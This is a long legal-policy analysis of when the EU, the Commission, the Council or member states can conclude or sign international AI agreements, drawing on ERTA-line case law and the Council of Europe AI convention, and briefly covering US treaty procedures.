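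The Court rejected the claim in November 1994. The barge scheme could not have achieved its aim through internal rules alone, because the Swiss vessels were part of the problem. For services, by contrast, the Community could let firms from one member state trade freely in another without first settling how it would treat firms from elsewhere. It could also harmonise intellectual property law internally without an international agreement. The Community and its member states therefore shared the power to conclude the two agreements.

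In the *Open Skies* judgments of November 2002, the Court considered the same argument about aviation. The Commission had sued eight member states over their bilateral air transport agreements with the United States. Against seven of them, it argued that an aviation market with so many foreign carriers needed a Community agreement, so national ones were unlawful. The Court held that a Community agreement might have been useful but was not indispensable, because the Community could have used its internal rules to set how member states dealt with the United States. The Commission won on two subjects that Community regulations already covered: computer reservation systems and the fares that foreign airlines charged on routes within the Community.

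These rulings limited the Community's exclusive power. The Court found that member states could still make their own aviation agreements on most points, but it did not find that the Community had no power to make one.

### When EU rules exclude the member states

Most disputes about exclusivity concern the ground established in ERTA, that an agreement might affect common rules. In Opinion 2/91 (March 1993), on an International Labour Organization convention about chemicals at work, the Court explained that an agreement can affect common rules without contradicting them.

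The convention set minimum standards, and so did some of the Community's rules on protecting workers. A state could follow whichever was stricter without breaching the other, so the convention did not affect those rules. The Community's directives on classifying, packaging and labelling dangerous chemicals were more demanding. The Council had been adding to them since 1967 to bring national laws closer together. The Court held that these directives already largely covered the area and that member states could not accept the corresponding part of the convention outside the Community framework.

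In *Opinion 1/03*, the Court of Justice set out in February 2006 how to make this comparison. The case was about a new Lugano Convention, which decides which country's courts hear cross-border civil disputes and how other countries recognise their judgments. The EU already had a regulation on both subjects for its own members. The Court required a specific analysis of the agreement and the rules in force, covering the scope, nature and content of those rules and the foreseeable development of EU law. Because the regulation formed a single coherent system, a convention setting up another one could affect it, so only the Community could conclude the convention.

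The planned convention had a disconnection clause, under which member states would keep applying Community rules among themselves. Negotiators often use such clauses to keep the two sets of rules separate, but the judges thought this one might be a sign that the convention did affect Community rules, since there would otherwise be less reason to include it. *Opinion 1/03, Lugano Convention* (2006), a case note in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Court had changed its test. Earlier it had mainly asked how far the Community had harmonised an area, but now it also considered how the agreement would affect the uniform application of Community rules.

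The test can cover negotiations as well as finished agreements. In *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), the Court of Justice applied it and stopped the member states from negotiating alongside the EU on a Council of Europe convention about broadcasters' rights, because the EU's competence was exclusive.

The test already limits what a single member state can promise on AI. If Britain and Canada invited France to join their hypothetical agreement on compulsory testing, French lawyers would have to compare it with the AI Act, which also requires developers of the most capable models to test them. The Act mostly sets uniform rules rather than minimum standards, so the argument that left part of the chemicals convention to the member states would probably fail. France would then need the EU to sign the agreement or authorise France to sign it.

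It is less clear how much weight expected rules have by themselves. When the EU joined the statement at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, negotiators were weeks away from a deal on the AI Act, so its main contents were foreseeable. But in the Lugano case the Court was judging how a convention would affect a regulation already in force. A legislative proposal would probably not be enough to exclude the member states from a field in which the EU had no rules.

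### Articles 216(1) and 3(2)

The Treaty of Lisbon put these results into two provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 216(1) lists four alternative situations in which the EU may conclude an agreement. Article 3(2) lists three in which only the EU may do so.

| Article 216(1): the EU may make an agreement where | Article 3(2): only the EU may make it where | Does this need earlier EU rules? |
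| --- | --- | --- |
| the treaties provide for one | no matching ground | No |
| it is necessary to achieve a treaty objective within the framework of the EU's policies | it is necessary to enable the EU to exercise its internal competence | No |
| a legally binding EU act provides for one | an EU legislative act provides for one | Yes |
| it is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope | it may affect common rules or alter their scope | Yes |

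The first row has no counterpart in Article 3(2) because whether the EU's power is exclusive depends on the subject. Its power to make trade agreements, for example, is exclusive under Article 3(1), but the treaties also expressly provide for environmental agreements without making that whole field exclusive. In the third row, a binding act that is not legislation can give the EU the power to make an agreement but cannot make that power exclusive on that ground.

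Erlbacher (2017), in *Recent Case Law on the External Competences of the European Union*, treats the two articles as separate steps, although they look alike. The first step is to decide whether the EU can act at all, and the second is to decide whether only the EU can act. He says the Court drew this distinction clearly in its 2014 opinion on the Hague convention on child abduction. Erlbacher was a legal adviser to the Commission and had represented it in several of these disputes, though he wrote in a personal capacity. The Court has since agreed with him on this point.

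If the EU has no power over a subject, only its member states may make the agreement. If the EU shares the power with them, it can use that power, and the member states can act to the extent that the EU has not. If the EU's power is exclusive, the member states need its authorisation. The absence of common rules means only that one ground for exclusivity is missing. The EU may still have a power because the treaties expressly provide for it or because an agreement is necessary to achieve an objective.

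"Necessary" appears in both Article 3(2) and Article 216(1), but it is much harder to satisfy in Article 3(2). There it keeps the strict meaning from Opinion 1/94 and *Open Skies*, which requires that the EU be unable to achieve its aim through internal rules alone. The Court has required considerably less under Article 216(1). The wording doesn't show this difference, so *The Development of European Union Implied External Competence* (2009) correctly predicted, before the new provisions had been tested, that lawyers would still need the earlier, complicated case law to interpret them.

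### Shared power without internal rules

By 2017 the remaining dispute was about what the EU could do with a shared power it had not used internally. The Court addressed this question twice that year.

The first case was Opinion 2/15, on a trade agreement that the EU and Singapore had initialled in September 2013. The Court of Justice's *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017) found that the EU had exclusive competence over all of it except non-direct investment, disputes between investors and states, and some provisions linked to these. Non-direct investment includes buying a company's shares without seeking to influence its management. The Commission had argued that an agreement on it would affect the treaty's own provisions on free movement of capital. The judges replied that "common rules" in the ERTA sense are legislation adopted under the treaties, not the treaties themselves.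 But they accepted that an agreement could be necessary to achieve free movement of capital fully, so the EU had a shared power.

A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The free trade agreement with Singapore* (2017), caused some confusion by stating that the agreement needed the participation of the member states. Read literally, this would mean that the EU can never use a shared power by itself. The point had large practical consequences because a mixed agreement, to which both the EU and its member states are parties, needs ratification in every member state as well as at EU level.

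*Germany v Council*, decided on 5 December 2017, clarified most of this. Niedźwiedź (2019) describes the dispute in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*. The EU had joined an international convention on rail transport in 2011, alongside most of its member states. In 2014 the convention's revision committee was due to vote on amendments, some of them about contracts for carrying goods and for using rail vehicles and infrastructure. The Council adopted a common EU position on the amendments. Germany voted against the decision and then asked the Court to annul part of it.

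Germany accepted that transport was a shared competence. But the EU had no legislation on these private contracts, and Germany argued that the EU could not use its competence externally before it had done so internally. France supported Germany and added that in transport the EU could conclude agreements only where Article 3(2) made its competence exclusive. The Council claimed that the EU's competence was exclusive, and argued that a shared competence would be enough even if it was not. The Commission supported this second argument and added that nothing in the treaties requires the EU to exercise a shared competence for the first time through internal legislation.

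The Court rejected Germany's case. As Niedźwiedź explains, the Court held that the necessity ground in Article 216(1) does not depend on earlier EU rules, unlike the ground that an agreement may affect common rules. The convention aimed to improve international rail traffic, partly through uniform law, and the amendments contributed to the objectives of the EU's transport policy, so they fell within the EU's external competence. The Court cited the Singapore opinion as an example of a shared power in a field where the EU had taken no internal action.

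The judges also explained that, in their earlier statement about Singapore, they had only acknowledged that the Council lacked the majority needed for the EU to exercise the shared power alone. The member states' participation was therefore a political choice on non-direct investment. But the Court had held that the system for disputes between investors and states needed the member states' consent, because it would have taken cases away from national courts.

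The Court had already held in the 2006 *MOX Plant* case, which Erlbacher cites, that the Community could make environmental agreements on matters that its rules did not yet cover, or covered only very partially. But the treaties expressly provide for environmental agreements and not for agreements on transport or AI, so *Germany v Council*, a transport case, is the stronger precedent for AI.

### Does this weaken conferral?

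One objection to this doctrine is that if the EU has only the powers its members gave it, judges should not be finding more. Dutheillet de Lamothe raised this objection before the doctrine existed, when he advised the Court on the ERTA case as Advocate General. According to Budai, he found the Commission's view attractive but concluded that by adopting it the Court would be making Community law itself and exceeding its role. Budai draws on Guy Fiti Sinclair's theory of how international organisations expand, which fits the period from 1971 to 2009 rather well. In this theory, the wording of the founding treaty stays the same while its content changes, courts make the change legitimate, and the member states come to accept it.

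Germany's version of the argument in 2014 was about democratic control. Decisions by the rail convention's revision committee could have much the same effect within the EU as a regulation or directive. If the Council could approve them in a field without EU legislation, the EU would get new rules that the European Parliament had no part in making.

The main reply to the first objection is that the member states have since consented by negotiating and ratifying Article 216(1), which expressly allows an agreement where one is necessary to achieve a treaty objective. The power therefore no longer depends on whether ERTA interpreted the 1957 treaty correctly. The EU must also still point to an objective and a policy in the treaties, whereas the WHO could not point to a comparable basis for addressing the legality of nuclear weapons. In *Germany v Council*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar relied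 on the treaty provisions on transport together with Article 216(1) and concluded that conferral was respected.

This reply seems enough to show that the power is lawful, but it leaves more doubt about how far the power extends. The test is easy to pass because an agreement qualifies if it merely "contributes" to one of the EU's objectives, which are broad. The Parliament must consent before the EU concludes most agreements in fields where the Parliament shares the power to legislate, so a new AI treaty would normally need its approval. But it has no such vote on the positions the EU takes in bodies that agreements set up, which was the type of decision Germany had challenged. An AI agreement that left its testing thresholds to a committee would therefore raise Germany's concern again, even if the Parliament had approved the agreement itself.

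The member states have a more practical safeguard in the Council, where the EU needs enough of their votes to use a shared power. It lacked those votes for the Singapore agreement. But a single member state can be outvoted, as Germany was on the rail amendments.

### A procedure for an AI agreement

An adviser can put the case law into six questions:

1. Do the treaties expressly provide for agreements on this subject?
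2. If not, which treaty provision gives the EU an internal power over it, and is an agreement necessary to achieve that provision's objective?
3. Does an EU act already provide for the agreement, or would the agreement affect common rules?
4. If the EU has a power, does Article 3 make it exclusive, taking foreseeable legislation into account?
5. Does any part of the text belong to the member states alone?
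6. Would the agreement's institutions interfere with the EU's own?

Suppose the EU, Canada and Japan draft a binding agreement on AI agents that escape their operators' control. The agreement requires cloud companies to trace any such agent running on servers they rent out, and to cut it off within an hour of a request from any party. Suppose also that the EU has no legislation on the subject and the Commission has not proposed any.

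The treaties have no express provision on stopping runaway software, and the trade provisions are a poor basis for the agreement because it is not mainly about trade. The most promising internal power is Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to help the internal market work. The Court has held that the EU can use this article to prevent future obstacles to trade between member states, but only if they are likely to arise. The EU would have a good case for using it if, for example, France and Poland were preparing incompatible shut-off rules for cloud companies. The case would be weak if no member state was planning anything, because safety concerns alone do not justify using Article 114. The agreement is probably most vulnerable on this point, so an adviser should ask for evidence of national plans before the negotiations go far.

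If Article 114 is available, necessity under Article 216(1) should not be difficult to show. An AI agent that loses its server in Dublin can move to one in Toronto, much as Swiss barges could keep trading on the Rhine even if the Community regulated its own carriers. Cooperation with Canada and Japan would help a shut-off system work throughout the internal market. The necessity ground does not require existing EU legislation.

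The power would probably be shared, because there are no common rules for the agreement to affect and no legislative act provides for it. The Commission could argue that foreign servers make the agreement indispensable, as in the barge case. But the EU could also bind cloud companies operating in its own market first and negotiate afterwards, which is close to the Court's answer in *Open Skies*. A careful adviser would therefore not rely on exclusivity. If the power is shared, France could sign a similar agreement with Canada in the meantime, as the Netherlands could make fishing commitments in the 1970s, provided France did not obstruct the EU's later action.

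If the draft also required intelligence services to help trace the agents, that clause would raise a legal problem, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The negotiators could remove the clause or make the agreement a mixed one, which member states join alongside the EU. The rest of the agreement would depend entirely on a power that the EU had not yet used to make internal rules, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose subject overlaps with the AI Act.

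The EU could then conclude the agreement alone if the Council had the votes. It would still need a law requiring cloud companies to obey shut-off requests, but Opinion 1/76 allows it to adopt that law at the same time as the agreement. The draft would conflict with the same opinion if it created a joint panel to issue the requests and gave the European seats to France and Germany, with the Commission attending as an observer. The negotiators would then have to redesign the panel so that the EU's own institutions represented the EU.

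## Who signs on AI for the European Union

The first AI treaty the EU joined is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, but it is separate from the EU. "The Council" on its own still means the EU's council of ministers. The EU negotiated the convention while its AI Act was only a proposal, which makes this the closest real case to an AI commitment made before internal rules exist. However, the EU did not sign until the Act was in force, so the precedent is weaker than it looks.

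Most of the AI texts that the EU endorses are not treaties. The difficulty with these non-treaty texts is usually deciding how much the Commission can sign without asking the Council.

### How the convention went through Article 218

Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure for the EU's binding agreements. Outside foreign and security policy, the Commission recommends opening negotiations and the Council decides whether to authorise them. The Council can give the negotiator instructions, called negotiating directives, and name a special committee that the negotiator must consult. It then authorises signature and later concludes the agreement, usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. To conclude the AI convention, the Council also needed the consent of the European Parliament, which could accept or reject the text but not amend it.

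EU institutions used to disagree about who arranges the signature once the Council has authorised it. The Court of Justice settled this in April 2024, when it ruled in a case about a fisheries protocol with Gabon (C-551/21) that the task belongs to the Commission. Four months later, the Council told the Commission to ensure the signing of the AI convention, subject to the convention's later conclusion (*Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union*, 2024).

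| Date | Step | The AI Act at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August 2022 | The Commission recommends negotiations | A proposal since April 2021 |
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises them | Still a proposal |
| 17 May 2024 | Negotiations end and the Council of Europe adopts the text | Agreed politically, not yet law |
| 13 June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act | Adopted |
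| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs the convention | In force since 1 August |
| 11 March 2026 | The Parliament consents by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions | In force |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the convention | In force |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies it | In force |

The Commission negotiated for about eighteen months without an AI Act and finished four weeks before the legislators adopted one. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), the European Parliament consents without conditions. The last step took place at a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

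### The competence argument in 2022 and in 2026

The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) bases the EU's claim to competence on the ERTA ground, that the convention might affect common rules. The AI Act had not yet been adopted, so the Commission first cited existing legislation on the products and services in which companies use AI, and on data protection, discrimination and fair trials. It then added the AI Act proposal, relying on the case law that takes foreseeable EU legislation into account. It found a very significant overlap between the proposal and the "zero draft", an early text of the convention that the chair of the negotiating committee had circulated.

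The existing rules covered much of what AI systems do, but only indirectly. A directive on toy safety, for example, applies to a talking doll whether or not it contains a language model. The overlap was so large because of the proposal. The proposal was a fairly good basis for a forecast because it was a complete text that the Parliament and the Council were already negotiating. A mere announcement that the Commission was considering a law would have been a much weaker basis.

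The Council of the EU accepted this reasoning. According to its *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), which contains the negotiating mandate, concluding the convention might affect "existing and foreseeable future common Union rules".

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) uses the same ground in Article 3(2) TFEU as the earlier decision, but the corresponding passage omits the word "foreseeable". By then the Council could rely on the AI Act itself and no longer had to predict what the legislators would do. It found that the scope and provisions of the convention "coincide to a large extent" with the Act, and it also mentioned data protection, non-discrimination and product safety law.

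The EU's lawyers seem never to have relied on the necessity ground in Article 216(1), which requires no earlier EU rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which asked the Council to authorise signature of the AI convention, states that the EU negotiated under the article's fourth alternative, which covers agreements likely to affect common rules. The necessity ground, which the Court applied to the rail convention in *Germany v Council*, was also available, but the Commission had no reason to use it when it could argue for exclusive competence. A lawyer defending an AI agreement in a field with no EU legislation would therefore find the rail case more useful than the AI convention.

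The Commission proposed signature only thirteen days after the Act's adoption, but the EU could not have signed much earlier, because the convention did not open for signature until September. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the EU thought it had to pass the Act before signing. The EU was willing to negotiate on the basis of a proposal, and it is unclear whether it would have signed on that basis too.

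Starting early carried some risk. If the Act had failed in the spring of 2024, the Commission would have had a finished convention and a much weaker claim that only the EU could join it. Member states that wanted their own seats would have had a good argument for a mixed agreement. Other governments then negotiating with the EU could not be sure whether they would have one treaty partner or as many as 28.

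### Options A and B

In 2022 the member states' lawyers were particularly concerned about national security. The convention's zero draft excluded national defence but covered national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The convention might have applied to an intelligence service that used AI to select people for surveillance, and the EU could not have accepted obligations on national security for its members.

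The Czech government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote two versions of the mandate and asked the other governments to choose. Both are in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), dated 7 October.

Under Option A, the convention might cover national security. The option added a recital (a paragraph of reasons at the start of the decision) stating that national security should remain each member state's sole responsibility. It did not ask the Commission to give the convention the same scope as the AI Act. Because member states would then be responsible for part of the subject, Option A required them to cooperate closely with the Commission wherever competence was divided.

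Under Option B, the Commission would have tried to keep national security out of the convention. Its directives required it to seek provisions consistent with the proposed AI Act "including as regards the scope", and the Act excluded national security. Option B had no recital on national security and did not mention divided competence. It cited only member states' duty of sincere cooperation, which requires them and the EU to help each other carry out the treaties.

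A convention that covered national security would probably have needed the member states as parties alongside the EU. If its scope had matched that of the AI Act, the EU might have been able to join alone.

The mandate the Council adopted in November follows Option A's wording on both national security and divided competence, but the convention ended up closer to Option B's aim. It excludes AI activities related to protecting national security interests, although according to the European Commission, governments must still conduct them in line with human rights law. This exclusion removed the strongest reason the 2022 drafts gave member states for joining separately. A government that wants the EU as its only counterpart on an AI agreement should therefore pay attention to the scope clause early on.

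### The Commission's objections to its mandate

Both options also contained two changes that the Commission disliked, and the Council kept them. One named Article 114 TFEU, on the internal market, as the substantive legal basis. The other authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence.

The Commission called both changes legally incorrect in a statement of 16 November 2022, which the Council circulated with its *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). It argued that a decision to open talks requires only that the EU has some conferred power, and that nobody can identify an agreement's exact legal basis before knowing what it contains. It also argued that the mandate should have covered everything within the EU's powers, because the negotiators might raise matters outside the EU's exclusive competence.

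The Commission had two smaller complaints. It claimed the right of initiative over any later change to its directives, and it doubted that any part of the zero draft fell within the member states' exclusive competence. It still welcomed the Council's speed, accepted the mandate and reserved its rights.

The complaint about the legal basis now has little practical importance, because the Council later used Article 114 for signature and conclusion as well. The complaint about exclusive competence matters more for commitments made before EU rules exist. Without such rules, the EU usually shares external power with its member states, so a mandate limited to exclusive matters could leave the Commission with almost nothing to negotiate.

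The EU could use a shared power to make the agreement on runaway AI agents described in the previous section, but a mandate copied from 2022 would not let the Commission discuss it. That limit had little effect on the AI convention because existing legislation and the AI Act proposal supported a claim from the start that the EU's power was exclusive. For a subject with neither, the Council would have to word the mandate more broadly, and a careful adviser would check the wording before the first session.

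### What the 2026 decision claims

The 2026 decision concludes that the EU has exclusive competence over the convention and that "only the Union should become a party".

The best argument against the claim to exclusivity is that the convention sets minimum standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes it as a common minimum that lets parties give wider protection. The Court accepted that argument for part of the chemicals convention in Opinion 2/91, but it probably fails here because the AI Act generally harmonises national laws fully. A critic could add that the Act leaves low-risk AI mostly unregulated, while the convention covers any AI system that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council answers that data protection and non-discrimination law cover part of that gap. The claim to exclusivity is probably right,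 though the EU institutions agreed on it without a court judgment on this convention.

The decision repeats the convention's exclusion of national security and instructs the Commission not to discuss AI activities related to national security at the Conference of the Parties. The Conference monitors how the parties implement the convention and can recommend how to interpret it. A company selling a model that could help with cyberattacks is still covered by the AI Act, but a member state's intelligence service using the same model for national security is outside both the Act and the EU's mandate at the Conference. A foreign delegation that wants to discuss the intelligence service's use will have to approach the member states one by one, outside the Conference.

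Voting in the Conference created another difficulty because, if each party has one vote, the EU will have the same weight as San Marino, which signed the convention on the same day. The Council therefore wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. The Commission would cast them after coordinating with national governments. Each member state may also send a representative to sit in the EU delegation.

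Other parties have reason to resist this. If the Conference decided matters by simple majority, the EU's 27 votes could outvote all the others combined until the convention had at least 27 other parties. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so any one of the other parties can withhold its agreement.

If the EU cannot get 27 votes despite its best efforts, the Commission should, under the decision, propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU so that their votes count. This is legally possible even in a field of exclusive competence, where normally only the EU could join, because Article 2(1) TFEU allows the EU to empower its members to act there.

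Recital 8 limits the decision's use as a precedent. For any later agreement, including on AI, the EU must assess the division of competences "in light of the specific features of each such instrument". The recital adds that the EU and its member states should both be able to keep playing a direct and active role. This adds little legally, since the Court already requires a specific analysis of each agreement, but it expresses a political reservation. The governments accepted an EU-only convention in 2026 without agreeing that the next AI treaty would be EU-only too. If Canada and Japan started talks on testing frontier models, they could not assume from this convention that the EU would sign without its member states.

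### Binding texts that the Commission signs alone

In September 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the US government on enforcing competition law. The two sides would notify each other of cases, exchange information and coordinate their enforcement. The Commission had not asked the Council to conclude the agreement, and France, supported by Spain and the Netherlands, asked the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's act. The Court annulled the act in August 1994 (C-327/91).

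The Commission had argued that this was only an administrative agreement. The Court held that it bound the Community, not the Commission, so the Community would be answerable for a breach. The treaty gave the Council the power to conclude such agreements. The Commission also cited its wide internal powers to investigate and fine companies under competition law. The Court held that these powers did not change which institution could make international agreements, and that past practice could not override the treaty. The Council and the Commission approved the agreement together the following year.

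This judgment matters for the European AI Office, which also has a role in enforcement and would benefit from an arrangement to share findings with foreign institutes. Suppose the Office and the British institute agreed that each "shall notify" the other within 48 hours of finding a dangerous capability in a commercial model. The AI Act might well give the Office the information to share. But the promise would bind the EU, and neither the Office nor the Commission could make it without following the Article 218 procedure. Calling the text technical would not change this, since the competition agreement was technical too.

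### Non-binding texts

France challenged the Commission again, but the Court dismissed the case in March 2004 (C-233/02). The Commission and American trade officials had agreed guidelines on regulatory cooperation, under which each side would tell the other about planned technical rules and consult more openly. France argued that the guidelines were binding and that the Council should have concluded them. The Court looked at the parties' intention, as the International Court of Justice does, and found that they meant to apply the guidelines voluntarily.

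The Commission had hoped to establish that it could adopt any non-binding text. The Court sided with the Commission on the guidelines but expressly refused to accept that general rule, saying that the division of powers between the institutions still mattered.

The Court applied that qualification against the Commission in *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), decided in July 2016. Switzerland had promised money to reduce economic differences within the enlarged EU in a 2006 memorandum of understanding. When Croatia joined in 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum at the Council's request, under which Switzerland would give Croatia 45 million francs. Neither side regarded the addendum as binding. The Commission then decided to sign it on the EU's behalf without the Council's approval of the result, and the Council sued.

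The Commission relied on Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which makes it responsible for representing the EU externally outside foreign and security policy. The Council relied on Article 16, under which it makes policy and develops the EU's external action. The Court agreed with the Council because signing the addendum involved judging what was in the EU's interest in its relations with Switzerland, which was a policy decision even though it created no legal obligation. A request to negotiate did not include permission to sign. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a valid one replaced it, so that Croatia would not lose out.

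The Council has the better argument, because non-binding texts shape policy in practice. Most international AI commitments are non-binding, so if the Commission could sign all of them alone, it could settle much of the EU's international position on AI before the Council had considered it. The Commission's dislike of the approval requirement is still understandable. A slow procedure seems out of proportion for a text that creates no obligations, and EU officials may miss a summit at which their counterparts sign freely.

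The Council has applied the same reasoning to the AI convention. Its 2026 decision requires the Council to be involved in forming any EU position at the Conference of the Parties, "whatever its nature", including positions without legal effects. The decision specifically mentions positions based on Article 16(1) TEU.

### What is left for the AI Office

The addendum in the 2016 judgment involved money and the EU's relations with a neighbouring state. The Court did not lay down a rule for routine contacts between officials, so the judgment does not require the 27 governments to approve every email to a foreign institute. How far the Commission can act without their approval remains uncertain.

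Suppose the AI Office wanted to sign the text of the Australia-Canada memorandum with Canada's institute. The status clause would probably make it non-binding, which would avoid Article 218, but the Office would still need authority to sign. Naming contact points and comparing evaluation methods looks like ordinary work under its founding decision, which lists contributing to international cooperation among the Office's tasks. A plan to coordinate evaluation standards is harder to classify. The Commission could probably proceed alone if the two sides only compared technical notes, but if they agreed on which results should count as dangerous, they would be shaping EU policy on how to judge a model, and the Council should approve the text first.

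The Commission now asks the Council of the EU fairly often for authority to negotiate or sign non-binding instruments. The Council's *Summary Record* (2026) covers meetings in early June of the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors prepare the Council's decisions. The committee's 3 June list of items for approval without discussion included five such requests. Three were for authority to negotiate, including one on a competitiveness alliance with South Korea, and two were for authority to sign, one for a digital partnership with Brazil and the other for Pax Silica.

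### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. In March 2026 the Commission wanted to negotiate with the State Department about joining. The Council of the EU's agenda for 27 March, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026), included preparing an "authorisation to negotiate a non-binding instrument".

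The ambassadors did not approve it. Paulic reported in *Semiconductors* that there was broad support but that France would have voted against it. The French government reportedly feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests. It is unclear whether a single state could formally have stopped the decision or whether the others preferred to wait for France. Either way, one government's doubts held up a text without legal force, although even a treaty mandate normally needs only a qualified majority.

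According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission then assured the member states that the declaration was not legally binding. It also said that joining would not affect export controls, the screening of foreign investment or the division of competences between the EU and its members. The Commission promised to inform the Council regularly and seek its guidance, including on any change to the substance of the initiative.

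This was enough for France. The ambassadors approved the signature on 3 June, and the Council was due to confirm it on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). Roberto Viola, the director-general of the Commission's digital department, signed at the State Department later that month, as XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reported. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed the same day. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the signature as "on behalf of the EU". Asked about the signature, a Commission spokesperson said the Council had given the Commission a mandate, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

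The AI Office is part of the department Viola heads as director-general. If Viola needed the Council's permission for a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, the Office cannot expect to sign a comparable text on AI safety without it.

On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a second text under the same initiative, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI. The EU was not among the signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according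 to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anews. By early December, neither the Commission nor the State Department appeared to have announced a Commission signature, so it would be wrong to list the EU as a signatory.

The declaration is probably non-binding. In the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call themselves "participants" and declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to economic security. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on the security and resilience of AI. The wording is unlike that of the Doha minutes or the Kenya-Somalia memorandum.

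The Commission should ask the Council for a fresh authorisation before signing the San Francisco declaration. The permission it received in June covered the signature of one instrument, and the Court held in the Swiss case that approval at an earlier stage does not cover the signature of a later text. The Commission could argue that the declaration only carries forward an initiative the Council has already approved, but this argument is weak for that reason. The declaration also addresses matters that worried governments in the spring. It reaffirms cooperation on enforcing policies that protect technology from "undue access, influence, or control", which could easily include investment screening and export controls, and the Commission promised to seek guidance on changes of substance. Separate signatures by Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would not replace the authorisation, because three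 governments acting individually are not the Council.

### The Commission president and the Call for Control

The Commission president endorsed the Call for Control for the EU in September. The Call creates no legal obligations, so neither Article 218 nor the 1994 judgment applies. Under the 2016 judgment, the remaining question is whether the endorsement expressed an existing EU policy or made a new one.

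Some of the Call fits existing EU policy. The Commission president can defend the AI Act's testing duty abroad as part of representing the EU. The Commission could also point out that it has the right to propose EU legislation, so its president may say publicly what laws it favours. It would be very hard for the president to represent the EU if every joint statement required consulting the Council first.

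Other parts go further, especially the demand for independent evaluation and the proposal for an international institution. Supporting such an institution on the EU's behalf means judging what is in the EU's interest, which is close to what the Court reserved for the Council in the Swiss case. But the Call is an open appeal, not a text negotiated with one state, and its request is only that governments "explore" the idea. No judgment deals with a text quite like this.

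The endorsement is easy to defend if the Council approved it beforehand. Without that approval, the Commission would have a reasonable case on testing but a more doubtful one on the international institution. Finland's president helped launch the Call and Germany's leader signed it, but they acted for their own countries, so their support would not settle the matter.

A successful challenge now seems unlikely. Under Article 263 TFEU, a member state or the Council has two months to ask the Court to annul an act, and the Court's rules add ten days. The leaders launched the Call publicly on 21 September, so the deadline probably passed at the beginning of December. The Court might also have ruled that the endorsement was not an act open to challenge. The same doubt about authority would arise again, with more at stake, if governments began to draft the institution's founding text and the Commission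 offered to negotiate it on the basis of the president's signature.

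## Who can commit the United States on AI safety

In the EU, the Commission and the Council disagree about which of them may sign an AI text. In the United States, the disagreement is between the president and Congress, and whether the president can act alone depends heavily on what the text promises. A president can agree with China, without asking Congress, to open an emergency line for AI incidents. A binding promise that American companies will test every frontier model before release is harder to make without Congress, because no federal law requires those tests and a president has no general power to impose them.

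The Constitution sets out only one procedure for making international agreements. Under Article II, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But the government has also used executive agreements, which avoid the two-thirds vote, since at least 1792, when Congress let the Postmaster General make agreements with foreign postal services. According to a draft Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of foreign relations law, the authority for an executive agreement must come from the Constitution, a statute, an earlier treaty or some combination of these. The institute's members had not yet approved the draft when The ALI Adviser published part of it. Under international law, executive agreements have the same status as treaties that the Senate has approved.

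### Four ways to make a commitment

| Route | Who acts | Authority needed | What it could promise about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Article II | Compulsory testing, inspections or limits on training |
| Agreement approved or authorised by Congress | The president and majorities in both houses | A statute, passed before or after the negotiations | The same, ideally with the domestic rules in the same statute |
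| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president's own constitutional powers | Warnings about incidents, protection of shared secrets |
| Non-binding arrangement | The president, a department or an agency | The president's power over diplomacy, and legal authority for the work itself | Joint research, shared test methods, restraint in the government's own use of AI |

A treaty needs the support of 67 senators if all 100 vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify. A treaty could cover almost any AI safety measure that the Constitution permits. However, the Supreme Court's Medellín decision implies that Congress might still have to legislate before courts would enforce the treaty against companies. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but signing alone did not make the United States a party.

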